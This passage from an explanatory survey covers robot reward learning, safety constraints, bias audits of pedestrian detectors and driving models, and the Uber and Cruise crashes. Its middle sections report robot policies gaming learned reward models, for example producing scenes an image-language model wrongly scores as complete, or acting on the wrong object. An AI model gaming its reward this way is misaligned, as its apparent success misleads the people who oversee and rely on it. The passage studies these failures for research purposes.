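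In the harder test, the user wanted a simulated Franka arm to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A second version added more objects, in colours unrelated to the user's preference. The researchers also used the reward learned from Franka videos to train a different arm, a Kuka. The table compares RAPL with a reward model trained directly on the same 150 triplets. Correlation means the rank correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

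| Test | RAPL | Direct preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success, Franka | about 70% | no more than about 10% |
| Success, Franka with distracting objects | about 65% | no more than about 10% |
| Correlation, Franka | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Correlation, Franka with distracting objects | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Correlation, Kuka | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The researchers also computed the same optimal-transport reward from other pretrained encoders, without any human comparisons. Success again stayed at about 10% or below, and the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.19. Optimal transport was therefore not enough without the human comparisons. Maps of what influenced each encoder's output suggest that direct preference learning relied partly on the background and the robot's own arm. Doubling its data to 300 triplets helped, but direct preference learning still did much worse than RAPL. RAPL's success rate fell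 fairly gently with fewer triplets, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

These results have two important limits. The "person" was a program that ranked videos using the true reward, so the experiment did not test the effects of human fatigue or of concerns the researchers had left out. The policy also received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images, so the experiment tested the representation behind the reward. It does not show whether a policy that acts from images would learn to represent the same things.

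### Real rankings and a real arm

The 2024 follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used a physical Franka arm and rankings from a real person. For each of three tasks, the team trained a policy by imitation on 100 demonstrations that included good and bad habits. That person wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and to hold a bag of chips by its edges to avoid crushing them.

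The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. The team trained a RAPL reward on these rankings, used it to produce 200 artificial rankings, and adjusted the policy on those with DPO, which needs no trial and error. The user judged the arm's behaviour in 15 arrangements of the objects. The scores below are the share of good attempts.

| Task | Before | Direct learning, 20 rankings | Direct learning, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings made by hand |
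|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each score is based on 15 attempts, so a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. RAPL's small leads over direct learning with 60 rankings on the cup and fork tasks therefore mean little, but its improvement over the original policy is much clearer. RAPL also saves useful effort, because collecting 200 real rankings for one task took about a day.

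This time the policy acted from camera images, but its encoder was separate from the one shaped by the user's rankings. The team measured what the arm did but not what the policy's encoder represented. Because the team didn't run reinforcement learning on the physical arm, the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would stay aligned when a real robot searches for ways to increase it.

### Learned rewards that fail when a robot optimizes them

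A reward model can match people's preferences on nearly every comparison and still reward the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks. A robot arm reached for a target in the first, fed a person with a spoon in the second, and scratched an itch on a person's arm in the third. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

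| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. A reward based on distance to the mouth would score the spoon −30 when it is 30 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −20 when it is 20 cm behind. A reward based on signed position, which counts distances behind the mouth as negative, would score the same points −30, 0 and +20. The two rewards agree whenever the spoon is in front of the face, so the comparisons provided little evidence for the first over the second. The reward model learned something close to the second, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it.

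The feeding robot's bad behaviour earned an average learned reward of 277, compared with 124 for the successful policy, so poor policy training wasn't the cause. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the comparisons, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

This failure resembles goal misgeneralization, except that the reward itself was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. Reward confusion is also harder to notice, because reinforcement learning takes the robot into situations that neither the comparisons nor the usual accuracy test covers. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated people's answers noisier, accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply.

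In one of their experiments, the researchers hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model but left it the position of the spoon. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that lacked the same information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The reward model therefore needed to represent the food even though the policy did not. For the arm at the visitor's table, engineers would need to check whether both the reward model and the policy represent hands.

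These experiments used computer-generated preferences and measurements such as joint angles. A camera image contains many more features that could happen to correlate with success, so reward models that learn from images seem likely to have the same problem or a worse one.

### Robots that exploit image-based rewards

In 2026 many groups avoid collecting comparisons by having an image-language model watch the robot and score it. The scores can contain errors that a person would spot at once. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google DeepMind designed for robotics. The model gave a perfect 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

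Reinforcement learning can make such errors more common by rewarding the behaviour that triggers them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised a nut-assembly task with an image-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. It had learned to produce scenes in which the model wrongly judged the task to be complete. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also documents models that give contradictory scores to the same recording when someone paraphrases the task.

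A failure like the nut-assembly one is fairly easy to catch because the success rate stays at zero. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that is harder to catch. They used the reward model Robometer to fine-tune a policy that opens a drawer. The reward model distinguished successes from failures, and the policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and in training for a physical robot.

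They trace this to how the reward model scores different kinds of failure. In an invented example, it gives 0.1 when the arm stalls, 0.5 when the arm moves the wrong object and 0.9 when it succeeds. If these outcomes make up 50%, 20% and 30% of attempts, the average score is 0.42. Reinforcement learning makes attempts that score above average more common, so the arm moves the wrong object more often, at least until the average passes 0.5. Success also rises, so anyone who measures only success will miss the problem.

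Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no human labels. They edit the recorded images so that every object the instruction doesn't name appears in its original place, then score the attempt again. This removed the effect in both of their tasks and on the robot. At the visitor's table, though, the instruction doesn't name the hand, so the edits could hide that the arm had pushed it, just as Peng and colleagues' altered images could erase a hand.

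### Similarity judgements and corrections in words

RAPL learns from which videos a person prefers, so its representation depends on one person's taste in one task. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most similar. They train a representation on the answers, then use it to learn reward functions for different people and tasks.

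Asking people which movements are similar, rather than which they prefer, can help when several people share a robot. Suppose one person dislikes getting a cup late and another dislikes having an elbow bumped. Rankings from the first person alone may teach the encoder nothing about elbows. If that person instead groups together two movements that bump elbows, the encoder can learn to represent bumping, and the second person can later attach a penalty to it. The approach still depends on what people notice when they compare movements. SIRL also learned from low-dimensional information such as positions, which is much simpler than camera images.

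People can point out a missing feature more directly in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that edits a robot's list of named features when someone corrects the robot. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of these features. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX uses a language model to edit the list in up to three ways.

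- It adds a feature for distance to the laptop, if the list has none.
- It generalizes the feature to all electronic devices, because the user would presumably mind a wet phone as well.
- It masks features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

Adding missing features corrects an under-specific representation, and masking irrelevant features corrects an over-specific one. Demonstrations then determine the weight of each feature, because verbal descriptions give little information about how much each one matters.

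The team compared FLEX with methods that can only add features or only remove them, and with a language model that rewrites the whole list in one step. They scored behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simple grid worlds that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, against 0.69 for adding only, 0.83 for removing only and 0.78 for rewriting in one step. On a simulated Franka arm that received five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

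Twelve people also typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unintended effects. The difference between FLEX and the masking method was significant only for understanding. In a separate test, the team combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

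However, the researchers chose each preference beforehand and showed participants the movement to aim for, so the study tested how well people could convey a given preference rather than one of their own. FLEX also relies on the common sense of a language model, GPT-4o in these experiments, and fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't infer an unusual preference from common sense alone.

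FLEX edits named features rather than pixels. The visitor's "mind my hand" could add a feature for distance to hands, but another part of the system would have to find the hand in the camera image. If that part's encoder can't distinguish hands from flour bags, the correction won't help much. In a shared home, masking might also remove a feature that the visitor needs. For example, a user's complaint about spilled coffee could lead the language model to classify distance to hands as irrelevant. The experiments used one preference at a time, so they didn't test this.

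### Putting hazards into the objective as costs

Designers don't have to learn every interest from feedback. They can write some of them into training as costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for a simulated mobile robot that finds and picks up objects in houses. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot maximises its task reward $J_r$ while keeping its average total cost $J_c$ within a budget $b$. A common way to solve the problem is to put a price $\lambda$ on costs:

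$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big)$$

The algorithm raises the penalty for harm whenever the average harm exceeds the designer's limit, and lowers the penalty when the harm falls below that limit. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing the right penalty.

In the earlier example of the cup-clearing arm, sweeping straight across earned 1, going around earned 0.9, and a hand was in the way in 10% of episodes. Always sweeping therefore causes an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. Going around only when the hand is there lowers the average reward to 0.99 and prevents all collisions. This careful policy scores higher once the penalty per collision exceeds 0.1, provided that the encoder can detect the hand. But if the limit is 0.02 collisions per episode, an arm that hits someone in one episode out of 50 also satisfies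 it, because the limit applies to the average.

SafeVLA counts five kinds of hazard:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in tight corners
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can't see now
- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The simulator adds 1 to the cost for each violation. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per attempt in brackets. FLaRe is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to improve task performance.

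| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% (13.5) | 86.0% (10.3) | 14.0% (14.0) |
| FLaRe | 82.2% (12.4) | 91.2% (7.1) | 60.5% (43.4) |
| FLaRe with fixed safety penalties | 75.0% (4.8) | 91.8% (7.5) | 45.0% (18.2) |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% (1.9) | 92.8% (0.4) | 63.7% (8.1) |

Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA reduced the combined cost by 83.58% and raised average success from 78% to 81%. Reinforcement learning on the task alone made the robot far more successful than imitation did, but tripled the cost. Some of that increase is expected, because a robot that gets further into a task has more chances to break things. Even with constraints, the robot committed about eight violations per attempt.

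Zhang and colleagues mention harm to humans as a reason for the work, but none of the five hazards is contact with a person, so the cost does not penalize a robot for bumping into people.

### Successors to SafeVLA

Later methods try to make the limits stricter. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a penalty based on average safety violations allows occasional serious ones and can also make the robot too cautious everywhere. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. For example, an arm moving toward a hand 10 cm away can no longer avoid contact if it needs 15 cm to stop. While the robot can still stay safe, training optimizes only the task reward. Once the estimate indicates danger, training optimizes only the return to safety.

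The estimate needs a safety score for every image, which comes from an image-language model's answers to set questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The robot doesn't need this model after training. Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA's and with training that ignores safety. In the table, an attempt counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation, and the brackets again show average cost.

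| Simulated task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot crossing a cluttered room | 30% (22.2) | 34% (14.6) | 54% (6.9) |
| Finding an object in a house | 45% (13.2) | 59% (1.8) | 68% (1.4) |
| Finding and picking up an object | 15% (14.1) | 34% (9.0) | 49% (5.5) |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% (45.0) | 34% (13.4) | 45% (3.5) |

The researchers also changed the colour of obstacles and scenes after training. SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6 in the cluttered room and from 9.0 to 15.1 when fetching objects. ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 7.8 and from 5.5 to 6.2 in the same two settings. Safety training, like task training, can evidently teach a robot to rely on spurious features, much as the encoder learned to respond to blue gloves. A robot may avoid the obstacles it practised with partly because of their colour.

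Training on the detailed safety questions made robots succeed more often but also cause more harm. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the questions with a simple signal for whether the robot had collided, the reaching arm's success fell from 45% to 25%, and its average measured harm fell from 3.5 to 1.2. In the cluttered room, robots trained on the questions also completed more attempts without any violation but accumulated more harm overall. An owner might prefer these robots even though someone sitting nearby might not.

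Tayal and Nambi leave physical robots to future work. One obstacle is trial and error. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that feedback from physical robots is expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid some of that risk by estimating safety costs with a model that predicts future video. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs, without changing training. Such a layer could protect the visitor even if the policy ignores hands, but only if the layer can locate the visitor's hand on its own.

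### Whose preferences the robot learns

The people whose interests shaped these robots were mostly designers and users, and no experiment collected preferences from bystanders. Programs stood in for people in the simulated RAPL experiments and in those of Tien and colleagues. In the RAPL follow-up, a user ranked the videos. FLEX's participants conveyed preferences that researchers had chosen, and researchers also wrote SafeVLA's list of hazards. The feeding and scratching robots acted on a simulated person's body, but that person was the user.

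Asking bystanders to compare videos too would help, but owners could easily outvote them. Suppose 90 of 100 answers come from owners who prefer the direct sweep and 10 come from visitors who prefer the detour. The Bradley–Terry model fits these proportions by giving the sweep a reward $\ln(90/10)\approx2.2$ higher than the detour. The result would be the same whether the visitors mildly disliked the sweep or feared a broken finger, because each comparison records only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. Tian and colleagues list learning from several people as future work.

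A cost limit protects a minority better, because the owners' answers can't override it. But someone has to name the hazard and set the limit, and visitors usually have no say in either decision. Designers could easily extend ShieldVLA's safety questions with one about the distance to the nearest person. They would still have to check the scores, because image-language models make mistakes about drawers and toy monkeys. They would also have to put people or realistic dummies into the training scenes.

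## Audits and incidents involving robots among people

Robots already work among the public, most visibly as self-driving cars, and some have misjudged the people around them. The evidence comes mainly from audits, which run a system on thousands of cases to check whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, and from investigations, which each reconstruct a single crash.

A gap between what a robot represents and what people care about should matter more among people than in a laboratory. A robot that misreads an image can break someone's leg rather than just get a lower score, and streets and homes contain people and postures that training scenes lacked. The people at risk may also have had no say in the reward. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* that people in public spaces meet robots because someone else put the robots there.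 They cite near-collisions with a wheelchair user who travels backwards by pushing with the feet, and robots that trapped wheelchair users on a sidewalk.

A system whose mistakes are more serious doesn't necessarily do more harm overall. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 170 million miles, the cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in three categories: those that set off an airbag, caused any injury or caused a serious injury. These are the company's own figures, but the reductions are large.

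Injuries can fall sharply on average while one group benefits little. If human drivers injured 90 adults and 10 children over some distance, and driverless cars injured 10 adults and 8 children over the same distance, injuries would fall by 82% overall but by only 20% among children. Waymo's totals don't suggest such a pattern, but they can't rule it out.

### What reward trains in today's driverless cars

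Waymo and Tesla both use reinforcement learning. It is much less clear whether reward shapes what their cars see.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data. It outputs a learned representation and a list of objects with their properties. During training, the objects help supply feedback for reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether reward adjusts the encoder. In either case, having to list objects puts pressure on the encoder to represent a pedestrian even when the pedestrian makes no difference to reward. The cup-clearing arm's encoder was trained on reward alone, with no such pressure to represent a hand.

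Waymo's cars also contain a vision-language model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo (2026) describes the vision-language model as a source of hints in unusual situations, because it is too slow and has too little spatial awareness to control the car alone. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens this part of the system to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe.

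Tesla's release notes for its driver-assistance software, as summarised in IT之家's *特斯拉北美推送FSD v14.3.10* (2026), list better reinforcement learning and an upgraded vision encoder as separate improvements, so it's unclear whether reward played any part in the encoder upgrade. Some older Teslas benefit from reinforcement learning indirectly, because a smaller network learns from the newer cars' network how to handle each situation (互联网的那点事, *特斯拉发布v14 Lite，HW3车辆实现FSD功能升级*, 2026). Tesla lists dealing with pedestrians among the improved skills. If the larger network has a blind spot, the smaller one could well copy it without training on the reward.

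Tesla's driver-assistance software requires a person to supervise it, but the company's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A small number of Cybercabs began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to the US road safety regulator's notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026).

So reinforcement learning is in use near the public, but the published descriptions don't establish that it trained any of these cars' vision. The audits and crashes below therefore show what happens to people when a gap exists, but they can't show that reward caused it.

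### An arm that sorts photographs of faces

Hundt and colleagues audited a published method for controlling a robot arm. Its developers trained it by imitation and used a frozen copy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to help the arm follow instructions. Neither the imitation training nor CLIP involved reinforcement learning.

In the simulated test, the arm faced two blocks, each covered with copies of one person's photograph. The photographs came from 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. The arm then received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Other commands replaced "doctor" with words such as "criminal" or with racial and religious labels. The arm had up to three moves, so it could pack both blocks, one or neither. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials.

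The arm packed blocks with women's faces in about 40% of trials and blocks with men's faces in about 50%. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 37.5%, and highest for Asian men, at 49.1%. In one illustrated trial, the arm was told to pack the criminal and picked up a Black man's photograph first, then a white man's. A face contains no evidence about whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the researchers argue that the arm should have refused most of these commands.

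The averages are hard to interpret as harm because they combine compliments, insults and neutral descriptions. Being left out does not harm someone when the arm has been told to pack a murderer. Hundt and colleagues also count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. With 1.3 million trials, even a gap of about half a percentage point between Latino and Asian men qualified. The gap of more than 11 points between Black women and Asian men is much stronger evidence that the arm's choices depended on who was in the picture.

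Photographs on blocks are also very different from living people. The researchers suggest a more realistic case: a child asks a toy robot for the doctor doll, and the robot rarely chooses the one that the child sees as a Black woman. The main lesson for robots trained by reward is that they can inherit unequal treatment of faces from a pretrained encoder. Reinforcement learning late in training often leaves the encoder largely unchanged, and a reward for packing the right block would not correct the unequal treatment unless the training tasks tested for it.

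Later work raises the same concern about newer systems. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) argues that robots built on vision-language models can inherit and amplify those models' visual biases. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites studies in which delivery robots' route planning reproduced a city's segregation by age and race. Even a perfect visual encoder wouldn't fix that problem, because it doesn't depend on vision.

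### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a street image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 images from four collections, after adding labels for apparent age and gender. The detectors had learned from labelled images rather than through reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of people missed by the eight detectors on average and by Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate.

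| Group | Average of eight detectors | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 5.12% |
| Children | 43.89% | 26.57% |
| Men | 20.32% | 3.87% |
| Women | 21.52% | 4.16% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.15% | 5.21% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.71% | 3.04% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults, including the more accurate ones. The ratio of child to adult miss rates looked mild for the four pedestrian-specific detectors because they also missed many adults (34% to 45%), while Cascade R-CNN was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A team that checked only the overall miss rate would have judged the detector very good, because the data contained 19,524 adults and just 591 children.

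Li and colleagues think size is the most likely reason the detectors miss children more often. Children fill smaller bounding boxes, and the people whom all the detectors missed also had small ones. A hand at the edge of a robot's camera image has the same disadvantage because it also takes up little of the image.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Earlier studies, cited by both Hundt and colleagues and Li and colleagues, reported that detectors were worse at detecting people with darker skin. Li and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.44 percentage points, which was not significant, and three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Their comparison used a single American image collection with 789 darker-skinned people. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the detector, the images and the light, so neither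 result supports a general rule.

The detectors missed men and women almost equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. The difference at night was significant for six of the eight detectors.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined whether detectors miss pedestrians in some postures more than others, using 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. Detectors were more likely to miss people with their legs together, with straight elbows or seen from the side. The side-view result is worrying because a person crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side.

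Hidden legs raised pedestrian detectors' miss rates more than a hidden face or shoulders did. When detectors reported only people they were at least 25% confident about, the miss rate for pedestrians with a hidden ankle was higher by about 6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and about 28 for ALFNet. The data compare real pedestrians, so part of the difference may come from whatever hid the ankle. Still, a robot that learned about people mainly from whole bodies might do badly when only a hand is in view.

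These audits tested published detectors on single images. A self-driving car has several cameras, often lidar, and many chances to detect someone as it approaches. The figures are useful for identifying groups that a company should test separately, but they are therefore not estimates of how often any company's cars miss a child.

### Unequal decisions about when to stop

A car can detect a pedestrian and still not stop. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models decide differently depending on who is crossing. There was reason to suspect this because a US study had found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for human drivers to stop.

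The researchers used a vision-language model to describe photographs of real streets in which someone was about to cross. After checking and editing the descriptions by hand, they had 3,157 scenes. They then made copies that differed only in a phrase about the pedestrian, and asked each model whether the car should stop. Qwen-3's answer, from a small open model, was to stop 92% of the time when the description gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and only 10% when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. The oddness of that last description may explain part of the drop, since a paralysed person stepping into the road is hard to picture, but it doesn't explain the gender gap.

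Other models varied much less. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", where the rate was 95%. Most of GPT-4o's differences were not significant.

One feature of a person is harder to change in a photograph than in a text, so the researchers asked each image model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those guesses. They used only images where the same model had already judged that the person meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. Even so, the models' typical stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30%. A model that answers "no" after recognising the need to stop has made a bad decision rather than failed to see the pedestrian. The differences between groups are less certain, because a model's guess about someone's age or ethnicity may depend on distance, lighting or the street.

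Most of the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none was trained for this task. Waymo's arrangement, in which a fast system is in control and a vision-language model provides hints, should also limit the damage from one bad answer. The study is best read as a warning to teams that plan to let a general-purpose model make driving decisions directly.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

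| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
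| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked something at her position until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the category, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to detect that she was moving. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. None of the categories it assigned fitted a person pushing a bicycle across the road.

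Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk. In Fortune's (2019) summary, Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's account is slightly more favourable to the design, because the software could have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

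At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and travelling at 44.6 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, braking within the software's own limits would have stopped it in time, after about 42 metres. The software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was too close to stop.

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had designed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision, and it was designed not to brake hard in such cases just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

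In the terms used for robot encoders, the software's description of the scene was under-specific because it lacked a stable record of Herzberg's movement. The braking rules that acted on this description were also poor, and better categories alone would not have fixed them. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road because of a personal phone as the probable cause, rather than these software faults. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

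The faults came from fixed categories and written rules, not from reward. But they resemble the earlier blue gloves example because engineers had in effect assumed that people cross at crosswalks, which is mostly true, and the assumption failed when someone crossed elsewhere. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its category changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

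### The 2023 Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, in California, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car beforehand, so its vision had succeeded by the measure that detector audits use.

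The car failed after the impact, when it misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its rule for such collisions was to pull over to the kerb, so it drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's finding that a location error kept the car from registering that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent also found that a side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and that the car briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. It found no fault in the sensors and judged that a human driver would have done better.

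Pulling over after a crash is usually a sensible goal, but the designers presumably did not intend the car to do so with someone underneath it, and the software had no reliable way to represent that situation. The pedestrian audits found a similar difficulty with partly hidden bodies, though they did not test Cruise's software. Nothing in these accounts links either problem to reinforcement learning.

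California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Cases from 2026

Recent US cases raise similar questions, though regulators have answered few of them. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a federal investigation into nearly 2,900 Waymo cars. Waymo had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of the behaviour continued. The law requires drivers to stop because children may be crossing. A car might pass the bus because it doesn't recognise the stop signal, or because it recognises the signal but misjudges what to do. A fault in shared software can recur across a whole fleet.

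Regulators are also considering a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three videos as evidence and lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

A third company, Avride, recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. As background, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in which cars changed lanes into other vehicles or hit vehicles and objects in front of them. All 16 happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one person had a minor injury. The concern was mostly about vehicles and obstacles rather than people on foot.

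### What crash reports leave out

Companies must report certain crashes to US regulators, such as those that send someone to hospital. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* contains one such account, from Miami Beach in July 2026. A human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The account describes the movements of everyone involved, with the exact date and street removed, but not when the Waymo detected the cyclist or what it predicted. That may hardly matter in this crash, because the car had already stopped. When a moving car hits someone, readers could not tell from the same kind of account whether the car had a poor representation or made a poor decision.

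The NTSB could do so for the Uber crash because Uber gave it the car's internal data. The two investigations Cruise commissioned are less complete. Koopman (2024) notes that both exclude the company's safety engineering practices and that the technical one is redacted, although they contain enough to reconstruct the order of events. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those of its owner, General Motors.

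Crash reports also omit the harms that the audits suggest. If a car regularly stops later for some pedestrians than for others, those pedestrians wait longer or take more risks, but nobody files a report. Minor incidents can go unexamined too. Before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, and Arizona's authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies.

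### Which tests the rules require

In 2019 the NTSB criticised federal policy on automated vehicles for offering no way to evaluate them. In 2026, US manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit on the day commercial service began. The audit covers the technical data behind the certification, including how much the certification depends on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to the car. The certification is not evidence that anyone has measured how well the car recognises children, wheelchair users or people lying on the road.

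Some jurisdictions require tests of automatic emergency braking with dummy pedestrians. These tests are useful, but a car that brakes for a particular dummy on a particular path could still fail to brake for people in other postures or in poor light. The tests and the US order on reporting crashes also cover only road vehicles, so neither would apply if the cup-clearing arm hurt a visitor's hand.

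Academic researchers carried out all the audits by age, gender, race and posture described here, using published detectors and models. The software that drives a company's cars would need the same tests, with results reported separately for each group.
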